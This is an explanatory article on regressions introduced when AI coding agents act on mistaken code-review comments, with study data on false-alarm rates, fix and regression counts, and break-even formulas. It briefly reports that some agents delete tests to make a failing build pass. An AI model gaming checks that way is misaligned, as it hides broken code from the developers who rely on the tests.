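# Regressions caused when coding agents apply mistaken review comments

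## What is a regression caused by review?

In code review, a second party reads a change to a program before the change goes in. For most of the history of code review, that second party was a person. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal inspections of the 1970s, through patches that open-source developers emailed around, to the pull request, which GitHub made popular after its launch in 2008. A pull request is a proposed change on a hosting platform such as GitHub. It shows which lines the author wants to add and delete, and it keeps the discussion and automatic test results in one place until somebody merges the change into the main code or closes the pull request.

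AI coding agents (programs built on a large language model that can read a codebase, edit files and run commands) now both write and review pull requests. An author agent writes the change, a reviewer agent comments on it, and a fixer, which may be the author agent again or a fresh one, edits the code in response. This process is meant to remove bugs and often does, but sometimes code that worked before the review no longer works after it. A regression is behaviour that used to be right and has become wrong. A review-induced regression is one caused by the edits that follow a review.

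This arrangement is no longer unusual. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) cites GitHub's own figure that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the platform.

Cases where AI reviews AI-written code are fewer and harder to count. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. They treat the count as a lower bound because they could only recognise agents that leave a signature. A study of better-known projects found a higher share. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the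 Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and found that AI reviewers had commented on about 35% of them. Of the pull requests that received any review, 58.77% were reviewed only by AI.

### The review loop

A round of review begins when the author agent submits a pull request. The reviewer agent reads the change, sometimes along with the rest of the repository, and posts comments. Most comments refer to particular lines, and many propose an edit. The fixer then edits the code. Automatic tests may then run on the result, if the project has them and someone has set them to run. If the reviewer looks at the change again, another round starts. The loop stops when the reviewer has nothing left to report, the pipeline reaches its limit on rounds, or someone merges the change.

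How much of this happens without a person depends on settings. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot by default reviews a pull request only when someone asks. Owners can make the review automatic when a pull request opens, or repeat it after every push (an upload of new edits). Copilot can also pass its suggestions to GitHub's coding agent, which opens another pull request containing the fixes, though this feature is still in preview. If an organisation counts Copilot's approval towards those required for a merge, any later push cancels that approval.

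When a fixer acts on Copilot's comments, its edits are new code that the team can merge without Copilot having reviewed it. Copilot reviews a pull request only once unless someone requests another review or the owners have turned on review after every push. GitHub tells users to check Copilot's feedback carefully and add a human review.

### Comparing the code before and after one round

A regression caused by review is a behaviour that was correct when the code entered a review round and wrong when it came out. A bug that the author agent wrote and the reviewer missed does not count, however serious it is, because the code was already wrong when it entered the round.

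In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the simplest form of this comparison. They gave 116 programming-contest problems to two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (the latter through its Codex tool), and then had one of the models review each draft and return a final program. A regression is a problem where the draft passes all the tests and the reviewed program fails. A fix is the reverse. The reviewer received the same draft that was scored as the baseline. This is essential because, if the model had written a new draft for the reviewed condition, ordinary variation between runs would have looked like regressions or fixes.

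For any set of problems, then,

change in the number of passes = fixes − regressions.

A pass rate alone can hide regressions. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own drafts, 91.4% passed both before and after the review, because the review fixed three programs and broke three others.

Nearly all of this research uses tests to judge whether code is correct. A test is a small program that runs the code on a known input and checks the output. A pass-to-pass test is an existing test that passed before a change and should still pass afterwards, so it checks that the change didn't break what already worked. A fail-to-pass test fails before the change and passes once the requested work is done. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* asks human reviewers to require a similar test, a new one that fails on the old behaviour, as evidence that an agent understood the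 bug it says it fixed. Hidden tests are tests that researchers withhold from the agents and use for grading, so the agents cannot shape the code to fit them.

Researchers usually classify tests as pass-to-pass or fail-to-pass based on the code as it was before the pull request. A review round starts later, from the author agent's draft. If the draft works, it already passes the fail-to-pass tests, and a fixer can break those as well as the pass-to-pass tests. Measuring the effect of review therefore requires checking that every test the draft passes still passes after the round.

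### An invented example

The following case is invented. An online shop wants each product page to show the product's average rating, and the author agent writes this function:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if not ratings:
        return None
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The second and third lines are a guard. If the list of ratings is empty, the function returns None (Python's word for "no value") and the page prints "not yet rated". Without the guard, the last line would divide by zero and crash.

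The reviewer agent comments that the guard is redundant because every product has at least one rating. This comment is a false alarm, a finding that reports a defect in correct code. A product that went on sale this morning has no ratings. The fixer deletes the two lines. Three possible tests would give the following results.

| Test | Before the pull request | Author agent's draft | After the review round |
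|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 4 and 5 is 4.5 | fails (no such function yet) | passes | passes |
| The average of an empty list is None | fails (no such function yet) | passes | fails |
| The page of an unrated product loads | passes | passes | fails |

If the project has only the test in the top row, all tests pass after the fixer deletes the two-line guard, and the shop discovers the regression when a customer opens the page of a new product. The page-loading test is a pass-to-pass test, and if the project already had it, it would catch the regression at once. The empty-list test is a fail-to-pass test for the pull request as a whole. If researchers keep it hidden, they will record a regression that neither agent sees. If the author agent included it in the pull request, the fixer will see it fail and might restore the guard or delete the test as well. GitHub's guide warns that some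 agents remove tests to make a failing build pass.

Something close to this happened in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. GPT-5.5 had written a working solution to a contest problem using a segment tree, a data structure for answering queries about ranges of a list. When the model reviewed its own draft, it removed a check on the query's range. The rest of the solution was sound, but the check was necessary for one edge case, and the program went from passing the hidden tests to failing them.

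### Three routes from a comment to a broken program

The shop lost its guard because the fixing agent applied a mistaken review comment. Such comments are common enough to matter. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that 75% of comments in Copilot's most precise tier pointed to real issues, so a quarter did not. In one of the article's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a file outside the proposed change already handled missing products. An additional AI reviewer can inspect such files, and that file gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

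Acting on that warning would probably have done little harm. The fixer would have added a second check for something the app already checked, which would have cluttered the code. A false alarm causes a regression when the resulting edit removes or changes something the program depends on, so the share of comments that are false alarms doesn't measure the share of reviews that break code.

A correct comment can also lead to a regression. Suppose the reviewer in the shop example had said only that the function's documentation doesn't mention the None result, which is true and takes one line to fix. If the fixer adds that line and also "simplifies" the function, it has done more than the comment asked, which is overreach, and it may remove the guard. A more accurate reviewer would not have prevented this, because the comment was already correct.

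The remaining way for review to cause a regression involves two comments that cannot both be satisfied. Suppose one reviewer asks for a clearer result when there are no ratings, and another objects that a function called average_rating should always return a number. A fixer can close both comments by deleting the branch they disagree about, even though that branch was correct. Copilot combines its several reviewers' findings into a single review before anyone sees them, which should remove some of these conflicts, but reviews from separate products reach the pull request separately. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 4,773 agent-written pull requests with reviews both from the author agent's own product and from a different one. Reviewers could have contradicted each other on any of these, but the count doesn't measure how often they did.

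Identifying which of these routes led to a real regression requires the review comment as well as the code, and the record does not always include the comment. In one of Xiang and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with one built around a different data structure, and the new program failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in that experiment rewrote the code itself and was instructed to output only a program, so it left no explanation. The change looks like overreach, but GPT-5.5 may have wrongly identified a bug, or it may have reasonably tried to make the program faster and made a mistake in the rewrite.

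### Why the fixer tends to comply

A fixer could read the comment about the guard, look up where the ratings come from, and decline to make the change, but its instructions may give it little reason to. When a pipeline pastes a list of findings into a prompt and tells the agent to fix them, the prompt presents each finding as true. Unless the prompt also allows "no change needed" as an answer, leaving the code alone looks like failing to finish the task. The fixer also sees a claim that the code is defective and nothing that contradicts it, unless a test or a note in the code explains what the guard is for.

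In August 2026, GitHub added a menu that lets people close a Copilot review comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" (GitHub, 2026). An agent that handles review comments needs those options written into its prompt.

Allowing a reviewer to return the draft unchanged may not be enough to prevent regressions, however. Xiang and colleagues told their reviewer to return "either the original if it is correct, or an improved version", and all four pairings of writer and reviewer still broke some working drafts. They suspect this happened because the reviewer always had to produce a whole program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed any change. They suggest making that decision a separate step and keeping the writer's structure when in doubt, but they did not test the idea.

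Earlier research found that the success of a repair depends on the quality of the feedback. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models explain why their own programs failed and then repair them. When human programmers instead of GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 on self-correction in reasoning, which found that a model can become less accurate when it reconsiders its answer without any outside signal.

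In those self-repair experiments, Olausson and colleagues sent a program to repair only after it had failed a test, so repair could never break a fully passing program. A reviewer agent, however, can comment on code that passes every test the project has, and the fixer then starts work without a failing test to show that anything is wrong.

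## How often do AI reviewers report bugs that do not exist?

To measure false alarms, researchers show a reviewer code known to be correct and count how often it reports a bug. Jin and Chen (2026) did this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with over 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one, for more than 1,400 programs in total, and asked five models whether each program did what its description required. The models had to judge by reading, without running any code. The buggy programs are a necessary control because a reviewer that approved everything would never raise a false alarm.

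Jin and Chen tried three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, and another added a short explanation. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The models rejected these shares of the correct HumanEval solutions:

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
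| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (Mistral) | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model raised more false alarms under the full prompt than under the yes-or-no prompt. GPT-4o went from rejecting about a quarter of the correct solutions to almost three-quarters, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose by about ten percentage points. False alarms also increased for every model on the other two benchmarks. Of the three prompts, the full prompt is the closest to the work of a deployed review bot, which often proposes an edit.

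The full prompt told the model to answer yes or no before explaining, so a long written explanation can't have led GPT-4o to reject the code. Jin and Chen think that asking for a fix makes a model treat the code as faulty. They also concede that a longer prompt may suggest a different standard, such as good practice, when the question was only whether the code meets its description.

The stricter verdicts caught more bugs, but not many more. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs under the yes-or-no prompt and almost none under the full prompt, while its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. A fixer that acted on every rejection would therefore have tried to repair 267 more working programs under the full prompt, and at most 19 more broken ones.

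These percentages vary between experiments, even for the same model. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) ran a similar test on correct code only. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict and 89.0% when asked to explain and fix. In the 2026 paper, the rate also rose with the longer request, but both figures were far lower for the same model and benchmark. Within that paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate under the full prompt is 36.0% in the main results and 46.0% in the baseline for a separate test of a filter that runs each proposed fix.

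In their 2025 paper, Jin and Chen also tried two prompts that left out the request for a fix. With one, the model listed the task's requirements and checked the code against them. With the other, it described the requirements and the code's behavior separately, then compared the two descriptions. The comparison prompt raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions from 52.4% to 85.4%. Most other results also improved, but GPT-4o did worse on MBPP with the checklist prompt. The test included no buggy programs, so it can't show whether the new prompts made the models more accurate or only more lenient.

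### Most false alarms are about behaviour

For the 2026 paper, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models had given for rejecting correct code. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. To see what each looks like, suppose the task is "return the ratings above a given limit, in their original order" and the code is this correct function:

```python
def ratings_above(ratings, limit):
    return [r for r in ratings if r > limit]
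```

The complaints in the table are invented, and each of them is wrong.

| Stated reason | Share of explanations | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The function returns only the first match." |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function must raise an error if the limit is negative." |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "The loop stops before the last rating." |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "Ratings equal to the limit should be included." |

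Complaints about style, readability or speed were rare, so a fixer that acts on every complaint would mostly change what the program does, rather than something harmless like a variable name. To satisfy the last complaint in the table, the fixer would replace `>` with `>=`, and the function would start returning ratings it should leave out. The added requirement looks safer, but the new error would break any page in the shop that passes −1 as the limit to get every rating.

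Jin and Chen point out that the complaints about logic often lacked a counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong answer. They suggest requiring reviewers to provide one and to cite the exact part of the description that the code violates. A reviewer would have trouble finding an input that supports the complaint "returns only the first match".

A model can also correctly reject a program but report a bug that isn't there. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanations described the symptom accurately 98.2% of the time but identified the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also did the grading. In one of the paper's examples, a function that counts digits stopped its loop when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model correctly predicted that the output would be wrong but attributed the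 error to missing logic. The program needed only one number changed, but a fixer that trusted the diagnosis might have written a new algorithm.

Most of the models in this experiment are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from the second half of 2025. The task descriptions are also short and can be ambiguous. If a description asks for numbers "between 1 and 10" without saying whether 10 counts, a model that rejects the benchmark's own solution may have read the description differently. Jin and Chen acknowledge this, and it might help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of correct solutions on MBPP, where the description is usually a single sentence, and 26.2% on HumanEval with the same yes-or-no prompt.

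### Current models on code from real projects

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) partly avoids both problems. It introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that gives coding agents a series of requests in 140 open-source Python projects and grades each result with hidden tests. The requests have a median length of almost 500 words, and three models checked that each one contained enough information to pass the tests.

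For their review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 failed implementations by each of ten current models and paired each failure with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model wrote the code, and could write and run its own tests before deciding.

| Reviewer | Correct code rejected | Wrong code accepted | Pairs where it got both right |
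|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4% | 40.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.1% | 41.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.5% | 54.9% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.5% | 92.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.8% | 88.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.2% | 92.9% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.2% | 94.4% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.2% | 90.5% | 3.7% |

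The three OpenAI models rejected between 41% and 58% of correct implementations. The other seven models rejected hardly any correct implementations, but they accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These numbers depend on how well a reviewer can tell working code from broken code and how readily it rejects code. Changing only how readily it rejects code trades false alarms for missed bugs, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58.4% of the correct code and 59.6% of the wrong code, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the code worked. If it rejected code as rarely as Claude Fable 5 but got no better at telling working code from broken code, it would raise very few false alarms and miss nearly every bug.

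GPT-4o did much better in Jin and Chen's experiment, where it caught about 98% of the buggy HumanEval programs even under the yes-or-no prompt. The difference is probably due to the kinds of bugs used. Jin and Chen used known or deliberately inserted bugs in short functions, while the wrong implementations in BOBA-Bench contain mistakes that a coding agent made and did not notice before submitting its work, usually after running its own tests.

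An accuracy of 53% is worse than it sounds if the coding agent acts on every rejection, because most drafts that reach a reviewer are correct. The agents in BOBA-Bench completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. If 75 out of 100 drafts are correct, a reviewer with GPT-6 Astra's error rates would reject about 44 of the correct drafts and 15 of the wrong ones, so three out of four repairs would start from working code. A reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5's rates would reject about 6 correct drafts and 6 wrong ones. Half of the repairs would still be unnecessary, but there would be far fewer repairs, and 19 wrong drafts would get through.

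This rough calculation may be too pessimistic. Code counted as "correct" if it passed the hidden tests, so a strict reviewer may sometimes have rejected it for a real defect that those tests don't cover. Every item in the review experiment also came from a request that its author had failed at least once, so the requests were harder than average, and reviewers might do better on ordinary drafts. But the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the whole result, because even the best reviewer accepted the right version and rejected the wrong one in fewer than one in five matched pairs.

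Letting the reviewers run tests made little difference. The reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews, and when Cuadron and Gupta looked only at those reviews, none of the rates changed by more than two points. They also had four models write test suites from the request alone. The project developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of these suites, depending on the model. A reviewer can therefore support a false alarm with a failing test, which would give a fixer even less reason to doubt it.

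The strict reviewers rejected their own code less often than other models' code, even though nobody had told them which code was theirs. The three OpenAI models rejected 14–34% of their own correct implementations and 45–61% of other models'. Perhaps a model interprets an ambiguous request the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it. Pairing one of these reviewers with another company's author agent would then produce more false alarms. It would also catch more bugs, since these reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code and only 37–52% of other models'.

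### How developers answer review bots

In these experiments, the AI reviewer judges a whole program. No one has hidden tests for the individual comments a deployed bot makes, so researchers have to rely on developers' replies.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31,073 comments that CodeRabbit, a widely used review bot, posted on 239 GitHub projects between September 2023 and September 2025, along with the developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

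Of all the comments in the study, 7,570 (24.4%) reported a problem that, according to developers, did not exist. Developers rejected 17,500 comments in total (56.3%), so these made up 43.3% of the rejections. They rejected another 4,141 comments because the design compromise was deliberate, 3,204 because of their own preferences, 1,763 because the comment raised something outside the purpose of the pull request, and 822 because it repeated a point they had already dealt with.

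About one in four of the CodeRabbit comments that developers replied to was a false alarm. But developers replied to only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit posted on code in these projects, and the study leaves out the other 91%. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, which would make false alarms look more common than they are. People also ignore comments they consider worthless, which would have the opposite effect. The 7,570 known false alarms are 2.3% of all the comments CodeRabbit posted, and the number among the comments without replies is unknown.

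The labels add some uncertainty. Lin and colleagues sorted 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest, after checking that its labels matched theirs reasonably well. They instructed the model to count a reply as a rejection if it neither accepted the suggestion nor brought in another person, so the 56.3% probably includes some vague or undecided replies.

In 43.4% of the false alarms in the study, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was commenting on. In one case, it warned of missing imports for a function that the developer had already removed. In another 43.0%, it did not understand how the wider system worked. For example, it reported that a page would keep loading more results forever, and the developer replied that the server decides whether there is a next page. In a further 10.3%, the answer was in a file that CodeRabbit had not considered. More context would help with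 many of these false alarms, but not with those where CodeRabbit misread the code it was commenting on.

The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years, but the share of rejections that were false alarms did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Comments about how the program functions were more likely to be invalid than comments about maintainability (35.1% against 25.1%, counting repeated and out-of-scope comments as invalid). This agrees with Jin and Chen's laboratory finding that the faults models invented were mostly in behaviour.

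A second study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), reports much more favourable headline figures for three other reviewers. It covers 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on Python projects. Developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a resolved comment is not necessarily correct, because developers can mark a comment as resolved either after fixing the code or after deciding there is nothing to fix.

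An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the pull request's author had replied to a comment that stayed unresolved. In 114 of them, the author had accepted the comment but never marked it resolved. In 112, the author explained that the code was intentional. Only 67, about 14%, involved a suggestion that was factually wrong or based on something the reviewer had made up. Counting the 12 comments that overlooked an existing fix would raise that number somewhat, as would counting some of the 27 that the author disagreed with, in one case writing "I don't think there's a bug here".

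The 14% and CodeRabbit's 24.4% are not comparable because Cynthia and colleagues sampled only unresolved comments with a reply from the author, while Lin and colleagues included comments that developers accepted and fixed. In both studies, a large share of rejected comments were not false alarms.

### What people turn down and an obedient fixer would apply

Developers can be mistaken when they reject a review comment. CodeRabbit told one developer, for security reasons, not to set a value called "state" to the user's Slack ID. The developer replied, "But I will need the slack_user_id parameter later in the callback", and Lin and colleagues give this as an example of a false alarm. If the code was part of a Slack login, as the names suggest, the reviewer may have had a point, because "state" in such a login should normally be a value that an attacker can't guess. The developer was also right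 that the program needed the ID. An agent that deleted it without finding another way to pass it along would have broken the login.

These studies don't count false alarms that developers accept. If a reviewer asks for an unnecessary check, a developer may add it because that is quicker than arguing, and the comment then counts as accepted.

Developers often contribute knowledge at this stage that is not in the code. One reviewer in Cynthia and colleagues' sample suggested handling a missing value, and the developer answered that the team had discussed it and would "like the runtime error instead". The reviewer had described the code correctly, but a fixer that followed the suggestion would have hidden an error the team wanted to see.

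Contributors with more experience on a project seem more likely to defend its code as intentional. Cynthia and colleagues found that the most active fifth of each project's contributors did so in 81 of 284 discussions (29%), compared with 31 of 186 (17%) for the rest. An agent that starts each task with only the repository and a list of comments is more like a newcomer, unless someone has written the team's decisions down where it can read them.

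The share of false alarms understates the problem for a coding agent that applies every review comment. In the CodeRabbit study, such an agent would have acted on the 24.4% of comments that developers called false and another 29.3% that they rejected because of design, preference or scope. Some of those edits would have been harmless, such as adding error handling to a prototype whose developer didn't want any yet. Others would have rewritten working code for no benefit, as when CodeRabbit suggested compressing a list of readable test assertions into a loop.

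## How often does a review pass break working code?

In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a reviewer received a working draft 378 times and returned a broken program in 27 of those cases, about 7%. The rate ranged from 3% to 12% depending on which model wrote the draft and which reviewed it.

The 116 medium and hard problems come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects programming-contest problems and records their release dates. The researchers used these dates to pick problems newer than both models' training data, so neither model could have memorised the answers. They scored six arrangements: Claude Opus 4.7 alone, GPT-5.5 alone, and the four possible pairings of writer and reviewer. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, made one pass, and could not run code.

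| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Fixes | Regressions | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 26 | 5 | 104 (89.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 13 | 96 (82.8%) |

Review by either model clearly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. Claude's drafts did not improve after Claude's review, and ten fewer of them passed after GPT-5.5's review. Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's drafts also added about $0.16 per task.

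The loss is probably real, but 116 problems are too few to estimate its size precisely. GPT-5.5's review changed the result on 16 of Claude's drafts, 13 of them for the worse. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Correcting for the number of comparisons in the study raises this to 4.6%, just under the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for the gain from Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts is much stronger, at 0.1% after the same correction.

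### What to divide the regressions by

GPT-5.5's review broke 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts, or 12.3%. Xiang and colleagues give the regression rate as 11.2% because they divide by all 116 tasks, including ten where the draft already failed and so could not regress.

When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it caused regressions in 2.6% of all tasks, or 2.8% of working drafts. The two rates are close because nearly all of Claude's drafts worked. The difference is larger for GPT-5.5's drafts, of which only 83 worked. When Claude reviewed those drafts, the regression rate was 4.3% of all tasks and 6.0% of working drafts. When GPT-5.5 reviewed them, the rates were 5.2% and 7.2%.

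Dividing regressions by all tasks makes a reviewer look better when it works with a weak author agent. If an author agent gets 10 of 100 programs right and the reviewer breaks all 10, the regression rate over all tasks is only 10%, which is lower than GPT-5.5's 11.2%. The same problem distorts comparisons within the experiment. GPT-5.5's regression rate is more than twice as high with Claude's drafts as with its own when measured over all tasks, but 1.7 times as high when measured over working drafts.

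Likewise, the fix rate is the share of failing drafts that a reviewer fixed. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts (79%), and GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of them (64%). Each reviewer fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts, but with so few drafts, the standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 11% to 60%.

### The net effect of a review pass

A reviewer that fixes half of the wrong drafts and breaks one in twenty of the correct ones could raise or lower the pass rate, depending on how many drafts were already correct. If 70 of 100 drafts were correct, it would repair 15 and break 3.5, for a net gain of 11.5. If a better author agent got 95 of 100 correct, the same reviewer would repair 2.5 and break 4.75, lowering the pass rate by 2.25 percentage points.

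In general, if a share p of the drafts is correct, and the review fixes a share f of the wrong drafts and breaks a share r of the correct ones, then

change in pass rate = (1 − p)f − pr.

The first term is the share of all drafts that the review repairs, and the second is the share that it breaks. With f = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Share of drafts already correct (p) | Change in pass rate |
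|---|---|
| 70% | +11.5 points |
| 80% | +6.0 points |
| 90% | +0.5 points |
| 95% | −2.25 points |
| 99% | −4.45 points |

Setting the two terms equal gives the break-even point, p = f/(f + r), which is about 91% for this reviewer. Above that, a team that cares only about whether the code works would do better to skip the review.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for models that revise their own answers. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) extends it to any extra model call that takes in an answer and returns another, and calculates how quickly the break-even ratio of f to r rises as more drafts are correct. To break even, f must be at least 3 times r when 75% of the drafts are correct, and at least 19 times r when 95% are. Since f cannot exceed 100%, a reviewer that breaks more than one in 19 correct drafts will do net harm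 when 95% of drafts are correct, even if it repairs every wrong one.

Telling the reviewer to look harder for bugs tends to raise r along with f. Yang and colleagues tried different prompts on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and reading comprehension. When they asked each question again, the model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and changed 9% of its right answers to wrong ones. Asking it to find errors raised those figures to 49% and 32%, which lowers the break-even point from 76% to 60%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered the figures to 15% and 4%. The model is old and small and these were not coding tasks, so only the direction of the trade-off is likely to carry over to current reviewer agents.

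### Do the rates stay the same when the drafts change?

For Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts, p is 83/116, f is 26/33 and r is 5/83, so the formula gives a gain of 18.1 points, which matches the reported result. The match only confirms that the arithmetic is right, because the formula is what Reitich calls "an exact accounting identity", meaning that it holds for any set of before-and-after results.

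A team deciding whether to add a reviewer also needs to know whether f and r, measured on one author agent's drafts, hold for another's. The experiment allows a rough check. GPT-5.5 fixed 64% of its own wrong drafts and broke 7.2% of its own correct ones. At those rates, it would have made about six fixes and eight regressions on Claude's drafts, lowering the pass rate by 1.1 points. It actually made three fixes and thirteen regressions, lowering the pass rate by 8.6 points.

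Claude's higher starting point therefore explains about two-thirds of the swing from a gain of 12.9 points to a loss of 8.6. The rest comes from GPT-5.5 fixing fewer wrong drafts and breaking more correct ones. There were so few regressions that the difference in broken drafts could be partly luck.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude checks its work more thoroughly while writing, leaving few real bugs for a reviewer to find, and that GPT-5.5 then tends to rewrite the code instead. Claude did spend longer on its drafts, averaging 86 seconds to GPT-5.5's 39. But even if both models checked their work equally well, the ten problems Claude got wrong are probably harder than the 33 GPT-5.5 got wrong, so any reviewer would struggle with them. Claude's fix rate was also lower on its own drafts (30%) than on GPT-5.5's (79%).

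*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models that revise their own answers. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both less accurate, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. If f generally falls as p rises, a forecast that holds f fixed will overestimate the benefit of reviewing a strong author agent's work.

Evidence from outside programming supports the prediction that review does the most harm where most answers are already right. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, five models reviewed their own answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. In about 70% of the cases where review made an answer worse, the model had first flagged an error that wasn't there.

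Xiang concludes in LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) that "you always want a more capable model to review your work." He compares GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts to a junior engineer rewriting a principal engineer's code. The experiment is consistent with his conclusion, but it covers only two models, and the stronger writer was also the more careful reviewer. Writing and reviewing ability may not always go together, since the recent OpenAI models that Cuadron and Gupta tested as reviewers often rejected correct code.

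### Edits and rewrites

Xiang and colleagues also read some of the changed programs by hand and concluded that reviewers help when they fix a small flaw and do harm when they discard a working draft and start over. They call this pattern interpretive, and they did not measure how much of each draft the reviewers rewrote. This table checks the pattern against the six cases they describe, with the size of each rewrite judged from their descriptions.

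| What the reviewer changed | Writer | Reviewer | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a sorted list with a heap | Claude | GPT-5.5 | rewrite | broke it |
| Replaced the whole method with a different algorithm | Claude | GPT-5.5 | rewrite | fixed it |
| Deleted a guard on a query's range | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | small edit | broke it |
| Restored deleted values in a data structure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | small edit | fixed it |
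| Changed how optional digits are counted | Claude | Claude | small edit | broke it |
| Removed formatting marks around the program | GPT-5.5 | Claude | none to the code itself | fixed it |

The sorted-list case fits the conclusion best. The problem is to find the median of a window as it moves along a list of numbers. Claude's draft kept the window's numbers sorted, so the median was always in the middle, and it removed one number and inserted another each time the window moved. GPT-5.5 replaced the sorted list with a heap, which gives quick access only to the smallest (or largest) item, at the top. The number leaving the window is usually further down, where it is hard to reach, so heap-based solutions need extra bookkeeping to ignore it later. The paper does not identify the step that went wrong.

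The prompt may have encouraged this change. It told the reviewer to identify "inefficiencies" as well as bugs, and a heap is a standard way to speed up this kind of program. The instruction was reasonable because a slow program can fail in a programming contest, but it also gave the reviewer a reason to change a program in which it had found no bug.

The other two regressions don't fit. Deleting the range guard was a small edit, but Xiang and colleagues cite it as an example of a reviewer discarding the draft's data structure and starting over. In the digit-counting case, Claude changed how its own passing solution handled a boundary, which the researchers attribute to Claude treating a delicate case as an opportunity for cleanup.

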